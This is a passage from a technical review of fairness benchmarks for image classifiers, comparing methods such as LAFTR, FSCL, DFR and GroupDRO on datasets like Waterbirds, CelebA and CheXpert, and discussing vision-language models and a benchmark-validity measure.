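| GroupDRO | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| GapReg | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Seven other methods | 12 | 4 | 23 | 9 |

Of the 90 models, 39 harmed both groups, although the selection procedure chooses such a model only as a last resort. Validation results predicted test results poorly, with only about half the models falling into the same category on both. DFR seemed to help both groups on all seven datasets in validation but on only two in testing, probably because it refits its last layer on held-out images, which inflates its results on them.

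RandAugment clearly does best by the no-harm rule, making networks somewhat better for all groups. Tan and colleagues also credit it with consistent gains in parity, but their own figures show no sign that it makes networks treat groups more equally. The accuracy gap between groups was larger with RandAugment than with plain training on five of the seven datasets, rising on HAM10000 from 4.1 to 5.0 AUC points. Some of the improvements are also tiny. On CelebA, accuracy rose from 86.57 to 86.72 per cent, a smaller change than the 0.18 points by which plain training varied between runs.

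LAFTR's results were inconsistent. On Facet, where the task is to decide whether a person's face is visible, it raised accuracy for the worse-off gender from 64.3 to 68.6 per cent, the best result of any method. On HAM10000, it improved the equalised odds score from 86.8 to 93.3 and the parity score from 81.5 to 91.0, but AUC for the worse-off age group fell from 84.7 to 81.7, a loss that reporting only the two fairness scores would have hidden. LAFTR took about 45 per cent longer to run than plain training, averaged over four datasets.

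FSCL, the contrastive method, did better than LAFTR on most measures. It helped both groups on four datasets, and on Fitz17k it raised worst-group AUC from 88.4 to 89.8. On CelebA, its equalised odds score was better, at 85.5 compared with 81.9, but its accuracy was about a point lower. Tan and colleagues consider this promising for fair representation learning, but they did not probe any encoder, so it is unknown how much information about gender or skin type FSCL removed.

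### Are spurious correlations easier to fix?

Waterbirds contains no people, and the background, land or water, serves as the sensitive attribute. Tan and colleagues noticed that many methods improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds but rarely improved both on other datasets. They suggest that spurious correlations may be easier to fix than disparities between social groups, and advise against relying on datasets like Waterbirds in fairness research.

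On Waterbirds, ten of the 13 methods beat plain training on both accuracy and equalised odds, and none did on CelebA, UTKFace or FairFace. But two did on HAM10000, five on Facet and six on Fitz17k, so the results only partly divide between images of birds and images of people.

A simpler explanation is that the tests differ. In Waterbirds, half the test images of each kind of bird have a land background and half have a water background, so a model that stops using the background gains accuracy. Tan and colleagues split the other six datasets at random, and Jones and colleagues' theorem implies that removing a correlation should not raise accuracy on such a split. In four of those six, plain training already had equalised odds scores above 94, which left little to improve. A fair comparison would require testing the CelebA models on photographs in which gender and wavy hair are unrelated.

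The Waterbirds results are still the most useful in the benchmark for the question of whether these methods remove spurious correlations. Higher is better in every column:

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy on the worse background | Equalised odds score | Parity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 85.6 | 84.2 | 66.5 | 77.7 |
| Separate classifier per background | 74.6 | 64.5 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
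| GroupDRO | 85.5 | 84.5 | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| LAFTR | 85.7 | 83.9 | 68.2 | 77.5 |
| GapReg | 86.5 | 85.7 | 87.5 | 91.4 |
| FSCL | 86.8 | 86.3 | 90.0 | 92.5 |
| Resampling | 87.4 | 84.9 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| DFR | 89.8 | 89.1 | 97.8 | 98.6 |

The groups here are the two backgrounds, not the four pairs of bird and background that most research uses, and this choice hides a lot. Let d_L be how many percentage points more often a network recognises landbirds on land than on water, and d_W how many points more often it recognises waterbirds on water than on land. About 22.2 per cent of the test birds are waterbirds, so plain training's last two scores give

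(d_L + d_W) / 2 = 33.5

0.778 × d_L + 0.222 × d_W = 22.3

The solution is about 13 points for landbirds and 54 for waterbirds. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the plain network must have recognised fewer than half of the waterbirds on land. Its worst-group accuracy in the table is still 84.2 per cent, because each background group combines birds that the background makes easier for the network to recognise with birds that it makes harder to recognise. Coarse groups also hid the colour rule in the worked example.

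The same calculation gives a difference for waterbirds of about 48 points with LAFTR and 15 with FSCL, so LAFTR hardly reduced the network's reliance on the background. LAFTR's parity gap of 22.5 points also shows that its representation still contained information about the background, because the classifier's predictions alone could be used to identify the background with a balanced accuracy of 61 per cent.

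Grouping by background may also explain why GroupDRO failed. If it used the same two groups used to calculate the scores, their losses were nearly equal and there was almost nothing to correct. Resampling and FSCL, which can also take the type of bird into account, did far better.

DFR does not change the encoder, so a probe could recover the background as well as before. Yet its predictions were the most equal in the benchmark, and its accuracy was almost the highest. On Waterbirds at least, reweighting the features worked much better than trying to erase the background.

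Ordinary tuning can improve on plain training by more than LAFTR's small gain. LAFTR's equalised odds score was 1.7 points above that of plain training with an 18-layer network. Plain training reached 74.0 with a different optimiser, 75.7 with a smaller batch size and 80.6 with a 50-layer network. Tan and colleagues describe depth and batch size as having weak or inconsistent effects on fairness, which is reasonable for the other datasets but clearly wrong for this one. DFR's lead is too large for any of these choices to explain.

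### Models that never saw the biased training set

NH-Fair also includes vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about an image. Tan and colleagues asked the models, for example, whether the person in a photograph had wavy hair, without training them on any of the datasets. These open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 are far behind the best models now, so their results provide little evidence about current systems.

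Qwen2.5-VL, with 72 billion parameters, was 92.4 per cent accurate on Waterbirds and scored 94.0 on equalised odds. It was more accurate than every network trained on the dataset. It had the advantage of never having trained on these images, so it could not have learned their artificial link between birds and backgrounds. Other models still relied on backgrounds to some extent, and the largest LLaVA model scored only 80.9 on equalised odds.

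The same LLaVA model had one of the best equalised odds scores on CelebA, 97.4, but answered only 44.8 per cent of the wavy-hair questions correctly, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. This is levelling down, even though no fairness method was used. The model gave similar answers for men and women because its answers had little to do with their hair.

Larger models were generally more accurate, but their accuracy was not reliably more equal across groups. Over the five datasets that Tan and colleagues tested these models on, the average accuracy gap was 3.9 points for the smallest version of LLaVA and 7.3 for the largest. For Google's Gemma 3, the gap shrank from 10.5 points in the smallest version to 3.2 in the largest.

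### Benchmarks that disagree about the same methods

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) examined published results for 22 methods and found that their ranking on Waterbirds often does not hold on other datasets. This suggests that Waterbirds is not a good test of whether a method removes spurious correlations in general. Scores on Waterbirds correlated only mildly with scores on CelebA, and negatively with scores on NICO++, a dataset of objects photographed in different contexts. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. In NH-Fair, DFR similarly had the highest equalised odds score on Waterbirds but the lowest accuracy on FairFace.

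Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark. Plain training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree with others that pose a similar problem. To decide which problems are similar, they measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

K = log [ P(worst group's labels | reweighted model) / P(worst group's labels | plain model) ]

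The reweighted model is the same network trained with extra weight on small groups, so that relying on the correlation no longer helps. A high K means that reweighting makes the correct labels for the worst group much more probable. Unlike a count of how often the attribute and label occur together, K also depends on whether the network can detect the attribute. For instance, a network given only grey images cannot use colour, however strongly colour correlates with the label.

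| Benchmark | K | Spread of plain training's accuracy across groups | Spread of methods' worst-group accuracy | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column measures how quickly a benchmark's agreement with others falls as the difference between their K values grows. Higher values are better.

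Waterbirds did as well as any benchmark in the study on this last measure. ImageNetBG failed all three requirements, and NICO++ had a K of −0.47, so its difficulty seems to come from something other than a spurious correlation. Waterbirds can therefore test one specific skill well and still be a bad guide to which method will help on photographs of people. This makes the warning from Tan and colleagues reasonable, even though their explanation is doubtful. Bell and colleagues advise practitioners to calculate K for their own data and trust the benchmark with the closest value.

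Some of the difficulty that K attributes to spurious correlation on CheXpert may be ordinary class imbalance. Zong and colleagues found almost no difference in AUC between men and women on these X-rays, but in the table plain training's accuracy varies enormously across groups. The groups in this line of work usually combine the sensitive attribute with the label, and only about 10 per cent of CheXpert's images are labelled normal. A plain network could do badly on normal scans of every kind of patient simply because they are rare, and giving small groups more weight would correct that too. The best method on CheXpert was class-balanced loss, which gives more weight to rare labels and ignores the sensitive attribute.
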